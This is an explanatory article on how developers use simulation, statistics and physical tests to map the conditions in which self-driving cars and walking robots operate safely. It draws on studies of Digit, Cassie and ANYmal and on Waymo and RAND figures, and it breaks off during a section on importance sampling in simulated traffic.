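# Using simulation to decide where self-driving cars and legged robots can be safely deployed

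## What an operating envelope is and why physical tests cannot map it alone

Self-driving cars and walking robots increasingly run on learned policies. A policy is the program that turns what a vehicle or robot senses into steering, braking or joint commands. A learned policy is a neural network that developers train on recorded data, or by trial and error, instead of writing its responses rule by rule. Before they deploy it, they have to find out on which roads or slopes, in what weather and at what speeds it is safe. Physical tests are slow and expensive, and a failed test can wreck a robot or injure someone. Developers therefore run very large numbers of tests in simulation and use physical tests to check the results. How useful such a programme is depends on how the developers mapped the safe conditions, how much physical testing they saved, and whether the simulated tests matched the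 conditions the policy later met in use.

### Two learned policies

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned driving policy in which a large neural network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. That network is too big to run on a vehicle, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it and installs that. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and is rewarded or penalised for its actions. A separate validation layer on the car checks the paths the network generates.

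Among legged robots, Cassie, a two-legged research robot, is a good example. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reviews policies built for Cassie and similar machines. One is a network with a memory of recent readings that turns the robot's sensor data and a user's commands into joint commands. Its developers trained it in simulation and moved it to the physical robot with no further training.

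Neither policy comes with a list of safe conditions, and nobody could write one by inspecting the network. Its behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights adjusted in training, and no single weight corresponds to the friction at which Cassie slips. The range of conditions used in training is a reasonable first guess at the safe conditions. Bao and colleagues report that learned policies are typically robust only within their training range, and that ground friction, motor heating, payload and wear all drift after deployment. But a policy can also fail inside that range, at a combination of slope and load that rarely came up in training.

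The surroundings are just as hard to specify. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contrasts self-driving cars with curtain airbags. A manufacturer can define the temperatures and impacts that an airbag will meet, recreate them in a laboratory and measure how fast the bag inflates. Public roads are too diverse and unpredictable for that, so Kalra and Paddock call extensive road testing essential.

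### The envelope and its simulated estimate

Let *c* stand for one condition, say a wet concrete ramp at ten degrees with a five-kilogram load. Let p_real(c) be the probability that the policy fails in one physical trial under that condition, where "fails" has a fixed meaning such as a fall or a collision. Someone has to choose a tolerance *t*, the highest failure probability that is acceptable. The operating envelope is then the set of all conditions in which the policy meets the tolerance:

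E = { c : p_real(c) ≤ t }

Nobody can observe p_real(c) directly. Developers can run the policy through a simulated version of the ramp many times, count the failures and calculate an upper confidence bound, U_sim(c). This is a deliberately pessimistic estimate: at 95% confidence, the method yields a number at or above the true simulated failure probability at least 95 times in 100. The simulated envelope is the set of conditions that pass on this estimate:

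E_sim = { c : U_sim(c) ≤ t }

False confidence is the part of E_sim outside E, where the simulated tests passed but the physical failure probability is above the tolerance.

A physically unsafe condition can pass in simulation because of bad luck in the sampling, which more simulated runs will correct. It can also pass because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens physically under the same nominal conditions. More runs don't reduce this gap; they only make the estimate of the simulated failure probability more precise. If that probability is 0.1% and the physical one is 5%, the estimate will still be close to 0.1% after a billion runs. The opposite error also occurs, when a physically safe condition fails in simulation. The developer then loses money by giving up a usable road or slope, but nobody is hurt.

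NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "operating envelope specification" for a structured description of the driving environment, which would be the same for every car on the road. E, by contrast, is specific to one policy on one machine, and a software update can change it.

### Declared conditions, coverage and exposure

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a developer declares that a driving system will work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS means automated driving system. The regulation's examples include limits on place, weather and time of day. The wording follows J3016, the standard from the engineering society SAE that sorts driving automation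 into levels. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the regulation in March 2026, rewrote several neighbouring definitions but did not change this one.

"Designed to function" describes an intention. A developer can declare an ODD that includes heavy rain when the true envelope stops at drizzle, or exclude night driving that the policy handles well. The literature does not always distinguish the ODD from the envelope. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the ODD as the conditions in which a vehicle is *capable* of operating, which is much closer to E. *Setting AI in context* (2022) reports that the field has no common definition. Under the University of York's guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, the developer has to show that the vehicle is safe within the declared conditions, detects when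 they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show enough safety, further restrictions may be necessary, which means narrowing the ODD until it fits inside E.

Trimming it properly requires knowing how much of the domain the tests have reached. Coverage is the share of the relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a set of tests has included. It can be calculated only if the conditions have defined limits, a point that *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) makes in discussing OpenODD, an industry format for writing ODDs down. For example, "light rain" cannot be counted until someone defines it in millimetres per hour. A high coverage figure can still mislead, because it includes only the variables that somebody thought to list. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024), from a German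 research project led by Bosch and BMW, therefore adds a check against real driving, in which the developer compares road observations with the list of scenarios to find any that are missing.

Total risk depends on the failure probability in each condition and on exposure, which is how often each condition occurs in real use. If w(c) is the share of trials under condition *c*, the total risk is the sum of w(c) × p_real(c) over all conditions. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 99.9% of its trips on dry floor, where it falls once in 100,000 trips, and 0.1% on a wet ramp, where it falls once in 20. Overall, it falls about 6 times per 100,000 trips. A manager who tolerates 1 fall in 10,000 trips would approve the robot based on that average, even though the ramp is far outside the envelope and accounts for five of every six falls.

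The EU regulation defines "unreasonable risk" by the overall level of risk compared with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so it requires a total. Deciding whether to close a ramp or keep cars off a flooded street requires the risk figure for that condition.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is very small and the trials were clean anyway, then the failure probability is probably lower than *p*. To support the statement "the failure probability is below p" with confidence 1 − b, the tester needs (1 − p)^n to be no larger than *b*. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the zero-failure rule:

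n ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 − p)

For a robot on one slope, with *p* at 1% and confidence at 95%, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials without a fall. At this confidence level, the number is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small, so a tolerance ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials. A single fall invalidates the result, and a tester who planned from the start to allow one fall would need 473 trials.

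The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses, so any single verdict can still be wrong. If a developer tests 1,000 conditions and the policy's failure probability is just over 1% in each, about 50 conditions will still produce 299 trials without a failure by chance.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars, with one mile as the trial. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock stress that this is a lower bound, because it assumes that the cars kill no one. They also calculated the miles and time needed to measure the death rate to within 20%, and to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers.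 The figures below are at 95% confidence, and the times are for the same fleet.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
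| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the distance in the first cell, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a 95% reduction. This is strong evidence about the total risk of the service on the surface streets where it ran. But it does not complete the RAND calculation, because it counts deaths together with serious injuries and uses local human benchmarks that exclude freeways, whereas Kalra and Paddock used a national rate for all roads.

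The assumptions behind the zero-failure rule are a bigger obstacle. The software must stay the same for all *n* trials, but Waymo says it continually refines its driving system. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero unless the developer can argue that the old miles still apply to the new version. The conditions, or at least their mix, must also stay the same, so failure-free miles in dry Phoenix only support a claim about dry Phoenix. The trials must be independent, which is doubtful when a thousand miles come from one foggy night, or when a robot repeats a walk on the same patch of floor with the same warm motors. The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first run of *n* successes will eventually pass almost any policy.

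Even if every assumption holds, road miles are a poor way to map an envelope, because they include each condition only as often as cars happen to meet it. A hazard that occurs on one mile in 100,000 would be present on only 2,750 of the 275 million miles. If all 2,750 were driven without a failure, the rule would support only a claim of fewer than one failure in about 900 miles with the hazard present, which is a terrible standard for a car.

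A robot tester can choose the test conditions, but there are too many combinations to cover physically. Five variables, such as slope, friction, push force, load and speed, tested at five levels each, give 3,125 combinations. At 299 trials per combination, that is 934,375 trials. If each trial took two minutes, nonstop testing would take about three and a half years, and the robot would wear out long before the end. A simulator running 1,000 copies of the robot in parallel at real-time speed would finish in 31 hours. Modern simulators run faster than that, and falls in simulation don't damage the robot.

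Even a simulation is slow to estimate how often very rare events such as fatal crashes happen if it imitates ordinary driving. Researchers therefore use importance sampling, which makes dangerous encounters frequent in the simulation and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

### Kinds of simulation

The simplest kind of simulation replays a log, which is a recording of a real drive. Developers let the new policy decide what to do at each moment and compare its choices with what happened. The surroundings are as realistic as the recording, but they don't react to the new policy. If it brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind still follows its original path and may drive straight through the simulated car.

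A hand-built physics simulator calculates motion from equations for mass, force and contact, so the policy's actions affect what happens next. Engineers call this closed-loop simulation. Such simulators are the standard tool for legged robots. A simulator omits anything its builders did not put into the equations, such as grass that gives underfoot or a motor that weakens as it heats up. For cars, engineers also have to program how other drivers and pedestrians behave.

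Many driving simulations skip the sensors and give the policy a list of objects with their positions and speeds. This takes little computation and is useful for testing decisions, but it cannot show when the cameras would have missed a pedestrian. To test for such failures, a simulator has to generate the camera images and lidar readings too. Waymo's 2025 account describes turning a real scene into synthetic camera and lidar data with a different time of day or different weather. The accuracy of this data is limited by how well the simulator models the effects of light, water and dirt on the sensors.

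A learned simulator, or world model, uses a neural network rather than hand-written equations to predict what happens next. Waymo (2026) introduced one called the Waymo World Model. In one demonstration, the simulation begins by following a real event in which a vehicle came the wrong way, then switches to camera and lidar images that the model generates as the Waymo car evades the vehicle. This combines the realism of a driving log with the freedom to depart from it. But the simulator is itself a trained network, and it may be least reliable in the rare situations that testers most want to try, because such situations supplied little of its training data.

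Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of a simulation with the real component. The car's computer or the robot's motor runs on a test bench while software simulates everything else. Galbas and colleagues describe a series of tests that starts with software alone, moves to the test bench, and ends with a complete vehicle reacting to virtual traffic. Each step removes some guesswork about the machine. However, tests with real hardware are slower because they run only in real time, and a bench test can't show how the machine would handle a road surface that the software models badly. Galbas and colleagues want to move testing into simulation wherever possible, but they expect physical tests to remain a key part of the process.

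### Where the gap comes from

For cars, much of the gap is in the sensors. The EU regulation lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, including low sun dazzling a camera, among the disturbances a system must withstand even when no part has failed. Each changes the raw image in ways that are hard to compute. Most of the rest of the gap comes from other people's behavior. A simulated driver yields, hesitates or pushes in according to a model, but real drivers may treat a car with an empty front seat differently. In its 2025 account, Waymo concedes that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the situations and reactions its system meets when fully in charge, and that driving with a human test driver on board cannot do so either. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this because it has so much driverless mileage, but the remark is easier to believe because it also limits what Waymo can claim for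 its own simulator.

Bao and colleagues explain that small errors in modelling the stiffness or friction of a legged robot's foot contact change the ground forces and the timing of the gait. These changes can make the robot fall even when its policy walked well in simulation. Simulators treat the contact either as rigid, which captures the sharp change from sticking to sliding but takes a lot of computation, or as a spring with a damper, which is more stable but less accurate. Simulating soft ground takes so much computation that developers often train policies on hard, flat surfaces, and these policies then fail on carpet or grass.

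The actuators, the motors that move the joints, are next. A simulator frequently treats a motor as a perfect source of torque: the policy requests a twisting force and gets it at once. In a real motor the torque is proportional to the current *i*, and the current changes at the rate

di/dt = (v − R·i − k·ω) / L

where *v* is the voltage, *R* the electrical resistance, *L* the inductance, ω the speed of the motor and *k* a constant of the motor. Because of *L*, the current needs time to build up. Because of the term k·ω, a fast-moving joint has less voltage left to drive the current, so the torque drops just when the leg is swinging quickly. Bao and colleagues report that training without these effects often produces policies that are too aggressive or badly timed and that become unstable on the physical robot. This is false confidence in a pure form. The policy has adapted to a motor that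 does not exist, and a test in the same simulator, with the same perfect motor, will pass it.

In simulation, a policy often receives exact joint angles and body speeds without delay. On the robot, software estimates these values from noisy sensor readings, and the estimates arrive late and sometimes not at all. A correction that would have caught a stumble in simulation then comes after the foot has landed. The simulator also introduces smaller errors because it advances time in steps and approximates each impact.

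Developers can measure the machine more carefully and correct the simulator. Most also use domain randomization, which varies friction, mass, motor strength, delay and other settings between runs so that the policy does not depend on one exact value. Bao and colleagues point out that developers choose the ranges largely by rules of thumb. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot's values, and ranges that are too wide produce an overly cautious or unstable gait. Randomizing the settings also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If the simulated ground is always rigid, changing its friction will not make it behave like carpet. Developers still have to run the physical robot to find out how far the simulated failure rate is from the physical one, and some use estimators that combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones.

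## Finding where a walking robot stays upright: the scenario-sampling study of 2022

In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) describe an early method that uses trials from many starting conditions to find when a walking robot stays upright. They want to find the set of states in which a robot is potentially safe, and how safe it is within that set. They adapted the method from their earlier work on automated vehicles and believe it was the first of its kind for legged robots.

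### Defining the safe set

The tester starts by choosing which variables to explore. Together these form the operational state space, O. In the simplest test, O has two dimensions: the robot's current walking speed and the new speed it receives as a command. Other tests add the slope of the ground or the force of a push. Everything else, such as floor friction or which foot is on the ground, goes into a disturbance term ω, which follows a fixed but unknown distribution. The robot's state *s* then changes from one recorded moment to the next according to

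s(t + 1) = f(s(t); ω(t))

where *f* is the combined behaviour of the robot, its policy and the test. The tester does not need to know *f*. It is enough to start the robot in a state s₀ and watch it for *K* time steps, which makes one run, R(s₀, K). The set of failure states, here falls, is C.

A subset Φ of O is perfectly safe if every run that starts in Φ stays there and never reaches C. Weng and colleagues call this set the robot's operational design domain, but it is much closer to the operating envelope because the tester measures it.

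No finite number of trials can prove that a robot with some randomness in its behaviour will never fall. The definition therefore allows two kinds of slack. The resolution δ lets one grid point, or centroid, stand for all states within a distance δ of it in each dimension. The probability ε allows a few falls. If Φ_c is the set of centroids and their neighbourhoods cover Φ, then Φ is "εδ-almost safe" when

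P( R(s₀, K) reaches C ) ≤ ε, for s₀ drawn from Φ_c

### How the search works

1. The tester lays a grid of centroids over O, usually covering far more than the true safe set, and sets a counter N to zero.
2. The algorithm picks a centroid at random and runs the robot from there, for at most ten seconds in the published tests.
3. If the robot falls, the algorithm removes the states in that run from the candidate set, along with any centroids that earlier runs had linked to them. It also saves the states from the failed run in a list and resets N to zero. The next runs start from the remaining centroids nearest to the saved states, so the area around a fall gets extra testing.
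4. If the robot stays up but reaches a state that no centroid covers, the algorithm adds that state to the set and resets N.
5. If the robot stays up, the set has not changed and the list is empty, N goes up by one. The search ends when N reaches the required number.

The required number comes from the zero-failure rule, with ε as the failure probability and 1 − β as the confidence. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, the search needs 688 clean runs in a row. The published safe sets mostly use a looser ε of 2%, which takes 342. (The text gives 5% for two of the tests, but the figure captions and the reported count of 342 both correspond to 2%.)

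Weng and colleagues ran 15 searches with one controller on Digit, a humanoid robot. A search took 619 runs on average, of which 116 ended in a fall or failed to start properly. At ten seconds each, the 619 runs add up to less than two hours of walking, which a physical robot could manage. The main benefit of using a simulator was avoiding the damage from about a hundred failed runs per search, and the work of setting the robot up again after each one.

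### What the result guarantees

After 688 clean runs, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that a run from a randomly chosen centroid has at most a 1% chance of ending in a fall. This is an average over the set, so it can hide a centroid from which the robot often falls. Suppose the final set has 100 centroids, and the robot falls half the time from one of them and never from the others. The average is 0.5%, so the set meets the definition. With the 342 runs of the published tests, the final count has an 18% chance of finishing without a fall. An operating envelope that requires every condition to meet the tolerance would exclude that centroid, because its fall rate is far above the tolerance.

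The 2% limit applies to test runs of at most ten seconds, so a robot that only just met it would fall about once every eight minutes if every ten seconds of use were like a test run.

The restarts also weaken the confidence figure, because each new count gives an unsafe set another chance to pass. With a hundred restarts, the upper limit on the chance that an unsafe set passes rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The actual chance is probably lower, because the algorithm does not resume counting until it has worked through the states near a fall. A tester could avoid the problem by fixing the final set and running 342 new trials on it.

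The space between centroids is also untested. In one of the study's examples, a robot under repeated pushes survived at least 100 trials each at 0.2 m/s backwards, stepping in place, and at 0.4 m/s forwards, but at 0.2 m/s forwards it fell in two trials out of five. A grid with centroids at 0 and 0.4 m/s and a δ of 0.2 m/s would include that speed in the safe set even though no run started there.

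Finally, *f* was a simulated robot in every test. Weng and colleagues used MuJoCo, a hand-built physics simulator that was also the main environment for developing the controllers. A mistake in MuJoCo's contact or motor model could therefore affect both training and testing. Two of the controllers had walked on a physical Digit in earlier work, but the study did not map a safe set on hardware, so it cannot show how well the simulated sets match physical ones.

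### The cost of more variables

The zero-failure rule doesn't depend on the number of variables, so the same 688 runs are enough for two variables or six. But they test each condition less thoroughly as variables are added. With ten centroids per variable, two variables give 100 centroids and about seven final runs per centroid. Three variables give 1,000 centroids, so many get no final run. Six variables give a million, and the robot could fall every time at 10,000 of them without breaking the 1% limit.

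The tester could instead hold the total at about 100 centroids, but then each of six variables would get only about two values, such as a gentle and a steep slope. With ten values per variable, certifying every centroid separately at 688 clean runs each would take 68,800 runs for two variables and 688 million for six. Weng and colleagues chose δ as a compromise between resolution and effort, and none of their tests has more than three dimensions.

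Many other variables could be added to the 2022 tests, such as moving ground. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments*, report that Spot, Boston Dynamics' commercial quadruped, drifts noticeably when stepping in place on a ship in mild seas.

### Results by controller

The study covers six combinations of robot and controller. Rabbit is a simple biped that moves only in a vertical plane, while Cassie and Digit move in three dimensions. "HZD" controllers use hybrid zero dynamics, a way of designing a stable gait from the robot's equations of motion. "HZDRL" controllers combine this method with reinforcement learning. "RPPO" is a neural network with memory, trained by reinforcement learning. Weng and colleagues retrained it from published code.

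| Robot and controller | Sudden speed changes on flat ground | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, HZDRL | Could speed up to 1.5 m/s, but fell easily when told to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s | None reported |
| Cassie, HZD | Safe set about as large as Digit HZD's, but with the opposite strengths in speeding up and slowing down | None reported |
| Cassie, HZDRL | Safe near a steady speed, unsafe for abrupt changes either way | Pushes: the weaker side changed with walking speed |
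| Cassie, RPPO | Handled speeding up and slowing down | Alternating speed commands: fell at intermediate frequencies |
| Digit, HZD | See Cassie HZD | Slopes: safe set lay entirely inside Digit HZDRL's |
| Digit, HZDRL | Handled speeding up and slowing down | Alternating speed commands: unsafe only in some cases of slowing down |

On slopes, Digit's HZDRL controller can reasonably be called safer than its HZD controller, because it was safe wherever the HZD controller was and in other places too. The HZD controllers on Cassie and Digit can't be ranked this way. Their safe sets are about the same size, but a buyer who needs a robot to stop quickly should not choose between them based on the size of those sets.

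The Cassie RPPO result would be easy to miss with a few hand-picked tests. When the commanded speed alternated slowly, the robot followed it. When it alternated quickly, the robot more or less kept its current speed, but at rates in between, the robot fell. Weng and colleagues add that the physical Digit robot had a similar problem with its factory controller. Frequently moving the joystick back and forth could make it fall, until a firmware update apparently fixed the problem. The similarity is encouraging, but it does not validate the simulated set because Digit is a different robot with a different controller.

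One simulated robot withstood a 40-newton push along its walking direction combined with a 25-newton push from its left in all 100 trials. When the 25-newton push came from the right instead, it fell in five of ten trials. The robot was probably Cassie with HZDRL, since the study reports no other push results. With only ten trials, the fall rate for pushes from the right could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% at 95% confidence. For pushes from the left, it is below about 3%.

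An average fall rate would have hidden the difference between the two sides. Pooling the 110 trials gives a rate of 4.5%, while equal numbers of pushes from each side would have given about 25%, so the average depends on how many pushes the tester happened to apply from the right. An operator couldn't tell from either figure that people and doors should be kept away from that side.

A slight drift may explain why Cassie coped better with pushes from the left when walking at 0.2 m/s and from the right at 0.4 m/s. Without pushes, it tended to drift left at the lower speed and right at the higher one, by less than five centimetres in ten seconds, so those pushes worked against the drift.

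### Adversarial search

Much of the effort in scenario sampling goes into runs without failures, while adversarial search looks for failures directly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network, the adversary, to topple a quadruped called ANYmal. The adversary loses points for every moment the robot stays up and gains points for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors. A further penalty discourages abrupt changes in the attacks, so that they resemble disturbances the robot might really meet.

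The researchers first attacked a simple controller in simulation while the robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. Four standard tests applied pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, including random pushes, full-strength pushes in random directions and short impacts. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same force limit, toppled the robot every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who had five minutes each, only three made the robot fall.

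By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 trials without a fall support a fall rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. That bound covers random pushes, but not a well-timed sequence of pushes, which random sampling almost never produces. The 2022 safe sets have the same limitation because they hold only for the kind of push tested, a fixed force repeated every two seconds.

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, which ANYmal had used in a DARPA contest for underground robots. This time the adversary could send awkward speed commands and falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt. With tilt errors of up to 3°, the attack toppled the simulated robot and made the physical one start to fall, so the testers stopped it. With errors of up to 2°, both stayed up. The simulated and physical limits therefore agree to within a degree, although only along one axis. The errors are realistic, because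 ANYmal's tilt estimate can be off by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor.

The search cannot provide a safe set or the probability that such an attack sequence will arise by chance. After retraining the controller with the adversary present in 5% of simulated runs, Shi and colleagues found that a new adversary could not topple it even with errors of up to 5°. This is good evidence that the controller improved, but it does little to show that the controller is safe, because each adversary tends to converge on one type of attack and may miss others.

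Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) give a more general reason for caution in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*. They prove that if nothing is known about a robot, no order of sampling the same tests reaches a given result faster on average than any other. The average covers every conceivable robot, including absurd ones, so the theorem doesn't rule out faster orders for real robots, and they accept that knowledge of the robot can make one order better. I put more weight on their other argument, about comparing test methods by the number of falls they cause.

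A test method that causes more falls can still miss some that a method causing fewer falls would find. One test is clearly more demanding than another only if the robot's safe set under the first lies entirely inside its safe set under the second.

### Physical push tests

For years, researchers tested physical robots by shoving them, kicking them or hitting them with hockey sticks, none of which is repeatable. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, used a machine from injury research that drives a 6.4-kilogram ram with compressed air. They hit a Digit robot from the front 36 times as it walked in place under three controllers. The best controller withstood an impact of 26.4 kg·m/s, about that of a straight punch from an Olympic boxer.

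Harder hits did not always have worse results. Under the manufacturer's controller, Digit fell when the ram struck at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. Under a partly learned controller, it recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. Simulated tests had shown similar irregularities, and these results are some evidence that those were not just simulator errors. But single hits are not enough to distinguish an irregular safe set from chance, especially as the testers did not control which foot was on the ground.

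Points on the 2022 study's simulated force grid also have no exact equivalent in the impactor tests. The simulations specify a push by its force, but the force of a physical impact depends partly on how the robot gives way, so the impactor tests specify the ram's momentum instead.

van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, used a cheaper device that comes closer to the simulated pushes. A falling weight pulls on a rope attached to a standing Digit, and a controller releases the rope after a set time. They applied 79 to 214 newtons for 200 to 500 milliseconds, with up to five trials per setting. One learned controller had gaps in its sideways results, and sometimes survived a stronger pull after failing a weaker one.

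Its training helps explain this. The simulated pushes had been as strong as 800 newtons but lasted only 20 milliseconds, so their impulse (force multiplied by time) was at most 16 newton-seconds, while the physical tests went up to 107. After retraining with longer, gentler pushes, the controller passed every test, including an extra one at 258 newtons for half a second in each direction. Even so, five trials without a fall at one setting only show, at 95% confidence, that the fall rate at that setting is below 45%.

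van Marum and colleagues also found a gap in ordinary walking. When they commanded 1 m/s, the original controller averaged 1.13 m/s on the physical robot, but slightly under 1 m/s in simulation. For a robot like the simulated Cassie, whose weaker side changed between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, an error of that size could matter.

ASTM is developing a common test in its draft standard, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023). Different laboratories would also need to get similar results for the same robot. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (Capito, Castillo and Weng, 2024) proposes an algorithm for this and demonstrates it with frontal pushes on Rabbit.

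Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, combine physical and simulated results. They used data from a pendulum test under the draft ASTM method, which struck a Unitree Go2 quadruped and measured how far its position and heading had shifted once it steadied itself. That test had no matching simulator. For a Unitree G1 humanoid, they ran the same walking commands on the robot and in three versions of a MuJoCo simulation with different physical settings, such as joint damping. The simulated results helped narrow the confidence interval for the physical robot's average tracking error, but the guarantee depended on the physical trials. Because the result is an average, it does not show whether a safe set mapped in simulation has the same boundaries on the physical robot.

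## Estimating rare crashes in simulated traffic: the Michigan dense-learning study

In the 2022 robot tests, about one simulated run in five ended in a fall or a failed start, so a few hundred runs were informative. Cars crash far less often, and nearly all the driving in a simulator that imitates ordinary traffic is uneventful.

Suppose a driving policy has a crash probability *P* of one in a million per run. The tester simulates *n* independent runs and divides the number of crashes by *n*. The relative standard error of this estimate, which is its typical error as a share of *P*, is

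√( (1 − P) / (n·P) )

The tester needs about a million runs to see even one crash, because the number of runs needed grows as 1/*P*, where *P* is the probability of a crash in each run (*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, 2026). Bringing the relative error of the estimate down to 10% takes about 100 million runs, which will contain about 100 crashes. At ten seconds per run, that is almost 32 years of simulated driving.

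### Finding a crash and estimating how often crashes happen

Searching for crashes directly can save simulation runs, but the result is easily confused with a crash rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any scenario in which the system fails. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the surroundings. Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all failures.

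The adversarial search that toppled ANYmal was a form of falsification. It gives engineers a concrete failure to study, but the failure may be so unlikely that it will never happen in use.

Adaptive stress testing avoids far-fetched failures by training a reinforcement learning agent to favor likely disturbances. The agent controls disturbances such as the movements of a pedestrian or another aircraft. At each step, the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability is added to the agent's score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total ranks whole sequences by likelihood. If the run ends without a failure, the agent receives a penalty. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses the distance by which the failure was missed as the penalty, which guides the agent towards near misses and then failures.

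*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. The results became part of the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

The most likely crash sequence can be a tiny part of the total risk. Suppose one sequence has a probability of one in a billion, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in ten billion. The total is about one in a million, so preventing the most likely sequence would reduce the crash rate by only about 0.1%.

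A single plausible crash can be reason enough to hold a policy back. To approve a policy, a developer has to compare its failure probability with a tolerance, and only probability estimation provides that probability. A search that finds no failures may have covered the wrong scenarios. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation can also accomplish the other two tasks, because it collects failures and their likelihoods along the way.

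### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which makes crashes common in the simulation, corrects the estimate by giving each crash a weight. Let *x* be a complete scenario, p(x) its probability in natural traffic, and A(x) equal 1 if the policy crashes in it and 0 if not. The crash probability is the sum of p(x)·A(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution, q(x), leaves it unchanged:

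P = Σ p(x)·A(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · A(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*, in which each crash counts as p(x)/q(x) and every other run as zero. The tester can therefore draw *n* scenarios from *q*, known as the proposal, and calculate

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·A(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is *P*, as long as every crash possible under *p* is also possible under *q*.

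Suppose the policy that crashes once in a million natural runs crashes once in ten runs under *q*, and each crash has a weight of 1/100,000. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.00001, which is the correct rate of one in a million. The relative standard error is now √(0.9 / (0.1n)), or 3/√n, so 900 runs give the 10% precision that took 100 million natural runs.

In theory, the best *q* would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal *P*, and a single run would give the exact answer. But building this *q* requires already knowing *P*, so practical methods only approximate this *q*. A poor approximation can be worse than plain simulation, because a few crashes with enormous weights may dominate the average. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

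### How the background cars learn

A good proposal is hard to build for traffic, where one scenario contains hundreds of decisions by many drivers. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to help build one. They did the study mostly at the University of Michigan and published it in *Nature* in March 2023 as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*.

The Michigan researchers started with a simulator of natural traffic, which supplies *p*. They used large recordings of real driving to estimate how likely each manoeuvre is in each situation. Every tenth of a second, each background car draws one of 33 actions: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting positions multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions that follow.

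The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio per action, and such products can become very large. A 400-metre run at 100 km/h lasts about 14 seconds, or 144 decisions for each car. If the ratio were 1.1 at every step, the product would be about 900,000.

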